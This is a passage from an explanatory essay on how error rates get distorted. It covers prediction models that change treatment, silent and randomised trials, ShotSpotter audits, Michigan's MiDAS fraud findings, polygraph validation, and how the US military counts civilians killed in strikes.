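In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than AUROC. They also prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A model that helps or harms patients by changing their treatment must therefore lose its original calibration. If the hospital responds by retraining, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20% and the model looks perfectly calibrated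 again, but the patients still go without radiotherapy.

In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their results show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does. The proof also doesn't extend to policies that already varied between patients, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one.

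### Showing the output to some doctors and not others

Nobody can observe both Y_hidden and Y_shown for the same patient, but a hospital can observe each of them in comparable groups. It runs the model on every patient and randomly chooses whose doctors see the output. Suppose the model from the first example flags 200 patients, and the hospital hides the forecast for half of them. All 100 patients in the shown group die, compared with about 70 in the hidden group. The model's precision under ordinary care is the death rate in the hidden group, about 70%. The difference between the groups, about 30 deaths, is the harm done by showing the forecast.

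Lin, Liu and colleagues ran such a trial at two hospitals in Taiwan, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and reported it in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Their model uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. They randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. In the first, physicians received a warning on their phones when a patient's score was at or above the 95th percentile. In the second, the model scored patients in the same way, but physicians saw the results only after the trial.

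Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The relative reduction was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%. Almost all the benefit was among high-risk patients, who also received more intensive care when their physicians got the alert. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a summary of the trial, gives the figures for this group:

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
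|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as high risk | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Flagged patients who died within 90 days | 16% | 23% |

If an alert counts as correct when the patient dies, its precision was 23% when physicians didn't see it and 16% when they did. The alerts saved about seven lives for every 100 flagged patients, and ordinary scoring would count each of these as a false alarm. The model's sensitivity, the share of all deaths it flagged, would also appear to fall from roughly 46% to 40%.

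This is strong evidence that the alerts helped, but the trial couldn't establish exactly how, as the cardiologist Eric Topol points out in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. The same physicians treated patients in both groups, so the alerts may have made them more watchful with everyone, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one. Lin and colleagues disclose that several of them may profit from the system's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Trials like this are rare. Topol had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and none had reducing deaths as its main goal.

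Other trials avoid the problem of shared physicians by randomising whole practices or teams, which Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* describes a planned trial in 181 primary care practices in the United States. Some practices will see a flag on patients at elevated risk of an overdose, some will see the flag along with prompts to act, and some will see neither. In the practices without flags, patients enter the trial at the visit where a flag would have appeared, so the researchers can compare them with the flagged patients in other practices.

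### Silent trials before deployment

The test of the Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham was a *silent trial*, meaning that clinicians never saw the scores. All patients in a silent trial receive ordinary care, so their outcomes are Y_hidden.

Silent trials can also catch faults unrelated to feedback. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent trial data.

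A silent trial does not measure Y_shown. The radiotherapy model would easily pass one because its forecasts are accurate as long as everyone gets treatment, but the harm begins when the hospital acts on those forecasts.

### Ethical limits

Hiding a model's warning from doctors may lead to a patient's death. Randomised trials normally require *equipoise*, meaning genuine uncertainty about which group will do better. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) argues that silent use of a model complicates equipoise and informed consent, because doctors may not receive information they could have acted on.

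This objection is weakest for a new model. Until someone has tested whether the alerts help, patients whose forecasts are hidden get the care they would have had anyway, while patients whose forecasts are shown bear the risk of a bad one. If the model predicts death, showing the forecast may well be more dangerous than hiding it. A hospital can hide the forecast and keep treating the patient, whereas it could not ethically withdraw treatment at random to find out who would have lived.

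Once a trial has found a clear benefit, hiding the output becomes much harder to justify. Few would defend withholding the heart-risk alerts from another 8,000 patients in Taiwan just to keep the accuracy figures up to date. But without a group of patients whose output is hidden, a hospital that sees fewer deaths among flagged patients can't easily tell whether the model is getting worse or the doctors are saving more lives. Trials are also expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that patients and medical practice may change so much in that time that the model needs testing again.

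### Estimates without an experiment

Researchers can try to estimate the missing outcomes from existing records. *Prediction under intervention* means forecasting what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, instead of under whatever treatment doctors choose. Balcarcel and colleagues say such models work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers must assume they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

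*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These patients are useful evidence, but doctors may have kept treating them because they looked stronger than the forecast implied. Their survival would then make the model seem more mistaken than it was. In the example that opened this section, the doctors withdrew treatment from all 100 patients, so the records contain no such cases.

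## Errors that count only when someone proves them

When a *default label* fills in for missing evidence, as with the parking company's unchallenged fines, the error rate on file depends on how many mistakes people manage to prove. A reported US practice worked the same way, counting men killed in drone strikes as combatants unless later evidence cleared them. If nobody wrongly marks a correct output as an error,

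measured error rate = true error rate × discovery rate.

Suppose a system is wrong 30% of the time and people prove 5% of its mistakes. Of 10,000 outputs, 3,000 are wrong but only 150 are recorded as errors, so the measured error rate is 1.5%. The measured rate can never exceed the share of mistakes that people prove, so even if the system were always wrong, its measured error rate would be 5%.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret:

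| | True error rate | Discovery rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Second year, with better software | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Second year, with half as much checking | 30% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Second year, with better software and easier appeals | 15% | 20% | 3% |

Better software and less checking each halve the measured error rate, and the records alone don't show which one caused the drop. In the last row, the operator has halved its mistakes, but its measured error rate has doubled because it also made mistakes easier to report.

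### How ShotSpotter gets its accuracy rate

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire in cities. Software picks out loud bangs and works out where they came from. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs ShotSpotter, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within a minute. According to SoundThinking's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the system has over 170 customers and covers more than 1,100 square miles.

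The company advertises 97% accuracy and says only 0.5% of its alerts are false. It commissioned Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, to check these claims. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy at 97.63% for 2022 and false alerts at 0.36%, or roughly 1,000 of that year's 270,367 alerts.

Both figures are based on errors that police departments report. A department has to notice a possible error and tell SoundThinking, whose staff then decide whether it was one. Every other alert counts as correct. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that errors the police don't report never appear in the company's figures.

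Officers may often have nothing to report, because when they find an empty street they can't tell whether a gunman has left or somebody set off a firework. To be sure that an alert was false, they need evidence such as the remains of the firework. If they report 5% of false alerts, a reported rate of 0.36% means a true rate of 7.2%. If they report 1%, the true rate is 36%. Edgeworth's data do not include the share of false alerts that officers report.

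Edgeworth Economics tested whether customers who report few errors were distorting the result. The accuracy rate fell by less than 1% both when Edgeworth left out the tenth of customers who reported least and when it assumed they had reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile. But both tests compare customers only with one another. If every customer reports only a small share of its false alerts, the accuracy rate will barely change in either test and still be far too high.

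### What two city audits counted

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which the police responded to. In 4,556 cases (9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome), the response led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. Officers closed 29,480 of the alerts under a catch-all code for "other police service".

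The remaining 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. The data also contained 8,379 events marked as duplicates, nearly all of which the Inspector General kept. Because the two numbers are so close, many of the missing outcomes may be second alerts for the same incident, in which case 10.9% is the better figure.

Evidence of a gun crime is also different from evidence of gunfire. In one case, officers on their way to an alert stopped a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat, which doesn't establish whether gunfire set off the alert. But the count also leaves out 766 reports of damage to vehicles and property, some of which may have been caused by bullets. The Inspector General concluded that responses to alerts rarely produce documented evidence of a gun crime, which is a weaker claim than saying most alerts are false.

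The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, examines the standard in the city's contract with the company:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed) ≥ 90%

This measure resembles sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a real shooting. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105 / 135, or 78%, and failed. If it had sent 165 more alerts, all of them false, its score would have risen to 270 / 300, the 90% it needed to pass.

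Misses can also go undiscovered, because the police learn of a missed shooting only from a 911 call or a patrol. If they had heard of a quarter of the missed shootings, the true number of misses and wrong dismissals that month would have been 120, and the score would have been 47% even if every alert was real.

The auditors also looked at what officers found when they arrived. The police count a shooting as confirmed if they recover a gun, casings or video, or if there is a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting it. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts:

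| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

The share of false alerts that month could therefore have been from 5%, if every unconfirmed alert was a real shot, to 87%, if none was. Even 5% is ten times the advertised rate. However, that figure comes from one month in one city, shortly before the Independence Day fireworks, and some of the 47 alerts that officers ruled out may have been real shots.

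### Does missing evidence mean there was no shot?

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't prove there was no shot. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and people who fire from a car may drive away with theirs. Others pick up their casings because the police can trace them. Most shots hit nobody, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings from unconfirmed alerts, which it says anyone would recognise as gunfire.

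This is a good reply to anyone who reads the Chicago figure as a 90% false alert rate. But the company chose the recordings, so they don't show how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real. The same reasoning undermines the 97% figure, because the lack of a police complaint doesn't prove there was a shot.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* goes further and argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence that gunfire occurred". If an alert were enough to prove gunfire, no alert could be wrong. The recording behind the alert is more useful, because someone who didn't know how the company had classified it could listen and judge. But if the company's reviewer mistook a firework for gunfire, the second listener might too.

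The company also says that officers would stop trusting the system if it kept sending them on dead-end calls, and that Chicago's police had not raised false alerts as a problem. This is some evidence that false alerts are rare, but officers who can't tell a false alert from a real one have little reason to lose trust.

Another argument is that residents report very little gunfire. SoundThinking says 75–80% of shots in New York go unreported to 911, and Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution figure of 88%. But the Brookings research counted gunfire using ShotSpotter's own alerts, so a firework that set off an alert counted as an unreported shooting if nobody called 911. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings, only 27% had no 911 call. That figure is probably too low, because a 911 call is one way to confirm a shooting.

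### Newer audits

In Pittsburgh, the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) classed 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 as "productive". Alerts that led to arrests, assists or warnings accounted for 1.3 percentage points. The other 61.7 points were alerts that led to a report or to a clear indication that no report was needed, so an alert could count as productive even if officers found nothing worth writing up.

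The comparison with 911 calls is more informative, because the City Controller applied the same rule to both. The audit found that 61% of gun-related 911 calls were productive. In its broader breakdown of outcomes, 14% of calls and 16% of alerts led to a report, and officers found 24% of calls and 25% of alerts unfounded. ShotSpotter's alerts seem about as likely as residents' calls to lead to a report, but these figures don't measure how often either is right.

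Duke University's law school evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina, from September 2023 to March 2025. Its researchers had access to a company file called the "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook". However, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* reports that the available data did not include how often police verified gunshots at the scene, and that the researchers could not compare the accuracy of alerts and 911 calls.

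Much of the difference between the published figures comes from what each audit does with alerts that nobody could prove or disprove:

| Audit | Main figure | Alerts with no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics, 2022 | 0.36% false | Count as correct |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2020–21 | 9.1% led to a gun-crime report | Count among the other 90.9% |
| New York City Comptroller, June 2023 | 13% confirmed, 5% unfounded | Have their own category (82%) |
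| City Controller, Pittsburgh, 2018–23 | 63% productive | Count as productive if marked "no report needed" |

### When silence counts as fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits while working. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", the program automatically sent claimants a questionnaire when employers' wage records seemed to conflict with their claims. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a "default determination". According to a later appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers.

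Many of the apparent conflicts came from averaging wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, the average is $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming.

The errors came to light because people challenged them. Michigan Public (2015) reported that a man named Patterson hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and the judge found no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, had noticed a surge in such cases around the time the new system arrived. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first state review found 93% of the findings it checked were wrong, and that a member of Congress called for a review of all the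 findings.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for every fraud finding that nobody had appealed:

| Who made the finding | Unappealed findings | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The review reversed about 44,000 findings that the records had treated as correct. Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, so even if claimants had won them all, appeals would have uncovered about 10% of the known errors. The agency doesn't give the share that claimants won, but in the year to September 2016 judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. At that rate, the appeals would have exposed about 2,000 errors, or 4.4% of the known total. The measured error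 rate would then have been 3%, while the review implies that the agency was wrong in more than 65% of cases.

The 70% is also an imperfect measure of the truth. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The review therefore also decided cases by default, but in the claimant's favour, and some people it cleared may have been guilty.

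That is the right default for deciding whether to punish someone, because a fraud finding without evidence shouldn't stand. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency only had to reach the claimant and get information it hadn't had before. The agency also says that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so MiDAS's error in those cases was the finding of intent.

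The state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to a University of Michigan science policy programme (Ford School STPP, 2024).

### Confessions and the polygraph

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a suspect's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. To measure its accuracy in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they have usually relied on confessions. The psychologist William Iacono argues that this makes the test look far more accurate than it is, because examiners typically obtain confessions by interrogating people who have just failed it.

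Suppose 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects take a test that is no better than a coin toss. Fifty of each group fail. The examiners question all 100 who failed, and 20 of the guilty ones confess. The researchers then have 20 suspects whose guilt is certain. All 20 failed the test, so the test appears to be 100% accurate.

The 50 innocent people who failed the polygraph have nothing to confess, and nobody questions the 50 guilty people who passed any further, so both kinds of error drop out of the data. A confession can also clear other suspects in the same crime, but if examiners stop testing once somebody fails and confesses, the people it clears will all have passed earlier. Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the first examiner's result already determined which charts entered the study.

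### Reporting unresolved cases

The remedy for default labels is a third category, *unresolved*, for cases without enough evidence either way. The operator decides in advance what evidence will settle a case as correct or as an error, and publishes the number of unresolved cases beside the error rate. The benefits agency would then report 20 proven mistakes and 980 unresolved cases. New York's police already use such a category, "unconfirmed", for alerts, though they don't publish these figures or update an alert when detectives later find evidence.

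An agency often has to act before it can resolve a case, so it needs a default decision. For example, it may have to stop a payment when a claimant doesn't reply. But it can still mark the case as unresolved in its error record, which doesn't need a default.

Leaving unresolved cases out of the calculation would also be misleading. In New York, 47 of the 169 resolved alerts (28%) were unfounded, but without a random sample of the 771 unresolved alerts, nobody knows whether the same rate applies to them.

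An operator could also hide its mistakes by calling them unresolved, so the size of that category matters. If New York's police reclassified all 47 unfounded alerts as unresolved, the number of proven false alerts would fall to zero. But the unresolved category would grow from 771 to 818, and the highest possible share of false alerts would still be 87%.

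## Casualty classification in targeted-killing programmes

According to a 2012 newspaper report, the US drone programme counted the men it killed as combatants if nobody could establish who they were. By that account, it had no equivalent of the "unconfirmed" category that New York's police use for gunshot alerts nobody can resolve.

In a targeted killing, a state plans an attack on a particular person or on people it believes to be fighters. The organisation that carried out the attack then usually decides who the dead were. For each person killed, the ground truth, Y, is whether they were a combatant, and the label, L, is the status the attacker recorded. The dead can't contest their label, unlike the people Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud, who could hire a lawyer.

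### The reported counting rule

Citing several Obama administration officials, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in May 2012 that the government in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. If 100 such men die, 40 of them civilians, and each civilian has a 10% chance of being proved innocent, the government would record about 4 civilian deaths.

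Officials defended the rule to Becker and Shane as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, are probably up to no good. That may be true in some places. If 95 of every 100 men near such targets were fighters, the rule would mislabel at most five. But records made under the rule can't test this, because they will contain few civilians whether or not the men killed were fighters.

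Other officials were uneasy about the results, and one called the method "guilt by association". A senior official put the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama in the single digits, but three former intelligence officials found that hard to believe.

In an April 2016 speech, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, denied that the United States deems every adult male near a target a combatant. He said it considers all the available information about a person, including their activities and their role in an armed group. The White House had made a similar statement in 2013.

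The denial and the newspaper report can both be true. Becker and Shane described a default that evidence could overturn, so some men would still count as civilians. And Egan was mainly explaining how the government decides whom it may attack, while the reported rule concerns how it counts the dead afterwards. The government has not published the figure needed to settle the matter, which is how many of the men it recorded as combatants had that label because of positive evidence about them.

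### The treaty rule for doubtful cases

International law sets the opposite default. Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that anyone whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that any such presumption existed. The Pentagon revised it that month to direct commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

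The treaty rule governs whom soldiers may attack, so a government can follow it and still classify the dead by a different rule. But if soldiers wrongly kill a man whose status was in doubt, and officials then record him as a combatant despite that doubt, the records contain no sign that the soldiers broke the treaty rule.

The treaty's presumption would produce errors of its own if used as a counting rule. Of the same 100 men, 40 were civilians and 60 were fighters. If investigators can prove the status of 4 of the civilians and 18 of the fighters, the status of the other 78 men remains unresolved.

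| How the file treats the 78 unresolved men | Civilians recorded (true number: 40) |
|---|---|
| As combatants | 4 |
| As civilians | 82 |
| As unresolved | Between 4 and 82 |

The presumption is a good rule for deciding whether to fire, but a count of the dead can leave these men unresolved.

### "Enemy killed in action"

In October 2015 the news site The Intercept published the *Drone Papers*, a set of leaked military documents about US drone strikes. Some cover Operation Haymaker, a campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom only 35 were the intended targets.

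The military labelled the others "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. According to The Intercept's source, men kept this label unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they were not enemy fighters. This rule closely matches the one Becker and Shane had reported three years earlier, but it applied to a military campaign in a declared war zone.

The documents don't establish how many of the dead were civilians. Someone who wasn't the intended target may still have been a fighter, particularly if he was travelling with one. But a file that gives a known commander's armed bodyguard and an unidentified passenger the same label can't be used to tell fighters from civilians. The account of how the label worked also comes mainly from one person, anonymous at the time, who had reason to object to the programme.

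### Official totals and outside estimates

In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, outside the main war zones of Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By that count, civilians made up 2.4% to 4.7% of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period.

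The Director's office attributed the gap to intelligence that outsiders lack and to false reports spread by armed groups. It also repeated that men of military age could be non-combatants. Secret intelligence can correct a mistaken press report, but it is a poor check on itself. If an informant names the wrong man and the attackers later use the same informant's reports to decide who died, they will wrongly record that they killed the right man.

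Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm from air strikes, objects that the government gave no dates or details for the 64 to 116 deaths, which makes the figures almost impossible to check. Without a list of strikes, nobody can tell whether the two sides disagree about who died or are counting different incidents.

Similar gaps exist for other campaigns. In the table, the figures for Iraq, Syria and Somalia come from Airwars.

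| Campaign | Civilian deaths accepted by the US or its coalition | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes outside the main war zones, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 380–801 |
| War against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | 1,417 | At least 8,300 |
| Somalia, over more than a decade from 2007 | 2 | 71–139 |

The official figure is lower than the outside count every time. This is consistent with a default classification that hides civilian deaths, but also with exaggerated outside counts. Someone has to visit the strike sites to determine which explanation is right.

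### A survey of bombed houses in Iraq

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, did this in northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition was bombing Islamic State (ISIS). Over 18 months of reporting on the air war, the two journalists visited nearly 150 strike sites soon after ISIS had lost control of them. For the main part of the study, they tried to identify every air strike in three areas, including those that had hit their intended targets, and found 103.

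Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with Khan and Gopal, explains the method:

1. They started at one point in a town and went street by street, with guides who included a blacksmith and police officers.
2. They compared satellite images from before and after to make sure they had not missed any destroyed buildings.
3. They excluded damage from other causes, such as the houses of ISIS members that neighbours had demolished in revenge.
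4. They interviewed survivors and witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use.
5. They checked each reported civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.
6. They gave the coalition the coordinates and date range of every strike, to compare with its own logs.

One in five of the strikes had killed civilians. By the coalition's own figures for Iraq, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes had done so, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The rate on the ground was therefore 31 times the official rate.

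The study's main strength was starting from strikes instead of complaints. Investigators who examine only reported deaths have selective labels and can't calculate a rate.

The ratio of 31 compares three places with the whole of Iraq. Strikes on towns probably kill civilians more often than strikes on isolated positions, so part of the gap may reflect where the bombs fell rather than how the coalition counted. A comparison within the sample avoids this problem. Khan and Gopal found 75 civilian deaths in the sample, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them.

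Some of the 75 may have died in Iraqi air force strikes. Only 21 of the deaths remain if the count is limited to strikes within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's logs, and the coalition had not acknowledged any of those either. Khan also says the one-in-five rate held for the strikes they could attribute to the coalition alone.

Khan and Gopal think their sample was more likely to understate the civilian toll than to overstate it. It left out West Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and the period after the coalition let lower-ranking commanders call in strikes. US forces also had better informants in this region than elsewhere. Families with ties to ISIS had fled or were in camps, so their children's deaths are probably missing.

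The one-in-five figure includes some civilians who died because they were close to a real ISIS position, so it is not the rate at which the coalition picked the wrong target. Khan and Gopal write that many others died because faulty or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters.

In one of these cases, the coalition bombed the adjoining houses of two brothers in Mosul in September 2015. Basim Razzo survived, but the bombs killed his wife Mayada, his daughter Tuqa, his brother Mohannad and Mohannad's son Najib. The coalition posted a video of the strike and described the target as a car-bomb factory, but recorded it internally as an ISIS headquarters. Drone footage taken beforehand had shown no women or children. Khan points out that many women rarely left home under ISIS, so an ordinary family could look from the air like a group of men. The coalition counted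 all four of the dead as ISIS until the journalists raised the case.

### How the military assesses its own strikes

The US military assesses allegations that a strike killed civilians. Khan obtained more than 1,300 of these assessments for Iraq and Syria and described them in The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). Consistent Life's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), a summary of the investigation, puts the total at 1,311 and reports that the military judged 216 of the allegations (16%) credible.

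The military usually rejected an allegation because the evidence was vague or insufficient, or because it had no record of a strike at that time and place. In both cases "not credible" was the default label, so it often means only that nobody could prove a civilian died, rather than that none did. The second reason also depends on accurate logs. If a pilot's report puts a strike in the wrong village, the military will reject a true allegation from the village it hit.

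The investigators rarely looked for the missing evidence themselves. Khan reported that in all these records they visited a strike site once and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases.

This affects which mistakes come to light. In the military's assessments, misidentifying civilians as fighters played a part in 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The samples differ, but the higher rate at the sites Khan visited is to be expected, because an investigator who watches the same video as the people who chose the target can notice a car driving into the blast but will probably make the same mistake about who lived in the house.

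One of the largest failures was in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the investigation, US special forces bombed what they took for ISIS staging areas in July 2016 and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses. Khan found that more than 120 villagers had died.

In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) use the military's assessments to examine what the law requires after such events. They argue that some "mistakes" are serious enough to be crimes, and that states as well as individuals are responsible for preventing them. They find that those responsible often face no consequences. A commander can hardly answer for a civilian death, or learn from it, if the victim was recorded as a fighter.

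Similar doubts have arisen in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab since 2007. The Intercept (2019) describes a military finding that people killed in a strike there were not civilians. The military cited "circumstantial factors" and an association with al-Shabaab but explained neither. One of the dead apparently had no such association but was still counted as a terrorist.

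The standard for attacking people in Somalia had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded US special operations in Africa, told Amnesty International that men of military age seen with al-Shabaab members in certain areas then became legitimate targets. US Africa Command replied that this did not accurately reflect its standards. If Bolduc was right, an assumption once used to classify people after they were killed was now used to choose targets, and any man killed under such a rule would automatically meet the definition of a combatant.

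### The Pentagon's report on 2025

Congress requires a yearly report on civilians killed in US military operations. The latest is the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). In it, the department accepts that US forces killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen during a seven-week campaign against the Houthi movement. The figure for 2024 was two, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

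Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives an outside count for the same campaign of at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. Airwars had referred all three of the accepted incidents to the military. Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that another group, the Yemen Data Project, counts at least 238 deaths.

| Strike in April 2025 | Deaths accepted by the Pentagon | Airwars' estimate |
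|---|---|---|
| House in Sanaa | 5 | 3–4 in its initial report |
| Ras Isa port | 80 | At least 84 |
| Detention centre in Saada | 68 | Included in the campaign total |

For the first two strikes, the figures are close, and for one of them the official figure is higher. This is evidence against the idea that Airwars routinely inflates its numbers, but weaker evidence that either figure is right. Because the area was contested, the military's assessors did not visit the sites or interview witnesses. They relied on intelligence, images and public reporting, and also had Airwars' referrals. Both figures may therefore rest partly on the same local reports.

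Most of the disagreement is about incidents the Pentagon has not accepted. It has acknowledged 68% of the deaths that Airwars counts but only 10% of the incidents. Two of the three strikes it has accepted killed dozens of people each, while those it has not accepted killed two or three on average. Small strikes are easier to overlook and leave less evidence. The military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026, so the official total may rise.

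The military asks whether it is "more likely than not" that civilians were harmed. This test seems fair, and is much less demanding than requiring explicit proof of innocence. According to the report, the test is met if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the other information doesn't give greater reason to believe that they didn't. But an assessment starts only when somebody reports harm, so the military never applies the test to an unidentified man whose death nobody reports. Even when somebody does report harm, the assessment may go no further if the military can't match the reported harm to one of its operations.

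The official figures also arrive late. The report adds nine deaths from 2018, eight in a raid in Iraq and one in an air strike near El Burr in Somalia. The military had already acknowledged that the Somalia strike killed a woman and a child. It added a teenage male only in 2025, after civil society groups sent new information and assessors re-examined the video. One case can't establish that the military applied a different standard to him, but he is the kind of victim the reported counting rule would miss.

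### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean that it accused of carrying drugs. Turse reports that these attacks killed more than 120 people that year. The Pentagon's report covers operations in the region, although Airwars writes that it leaves the campaign out. The report states only that the military found no incident there in which civilian casualties were more likely than not.

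Officially, therefore, none of the more than 120 dead were civilians. This is partly due to the report's definition, which covers only civilians "who are protected as such" and so excludes anyone who has lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. The report describes the people attacked in the region as "narco-terrorists". If being on a targeted boat is enough to be classed as one, the report cannot record any civilian casualties on those boats.

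Whether the official figure is right depends on who was on each boat and whether they knew what it was carrying. According to Turse, a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. There is also a legal question of whether smuggling drugs makes someone a combatant, and experts whom Turse cites call the attacks extrajudicial killings or murder. If smuggling does not make someone a combatant, the official figure could be wrong about everyone on board even if all of them were smugglers.

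### Cuts to the office for civilian protection

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supports the staff who assess civilian harm. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The Pentagon also stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm.

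The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the database had been on track for first use in October 2025. Because of the cuts, the department may not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The official responsible for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to make sure it complied.

According to officials cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents, such as the US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported by August that the government might partly restore the programme.

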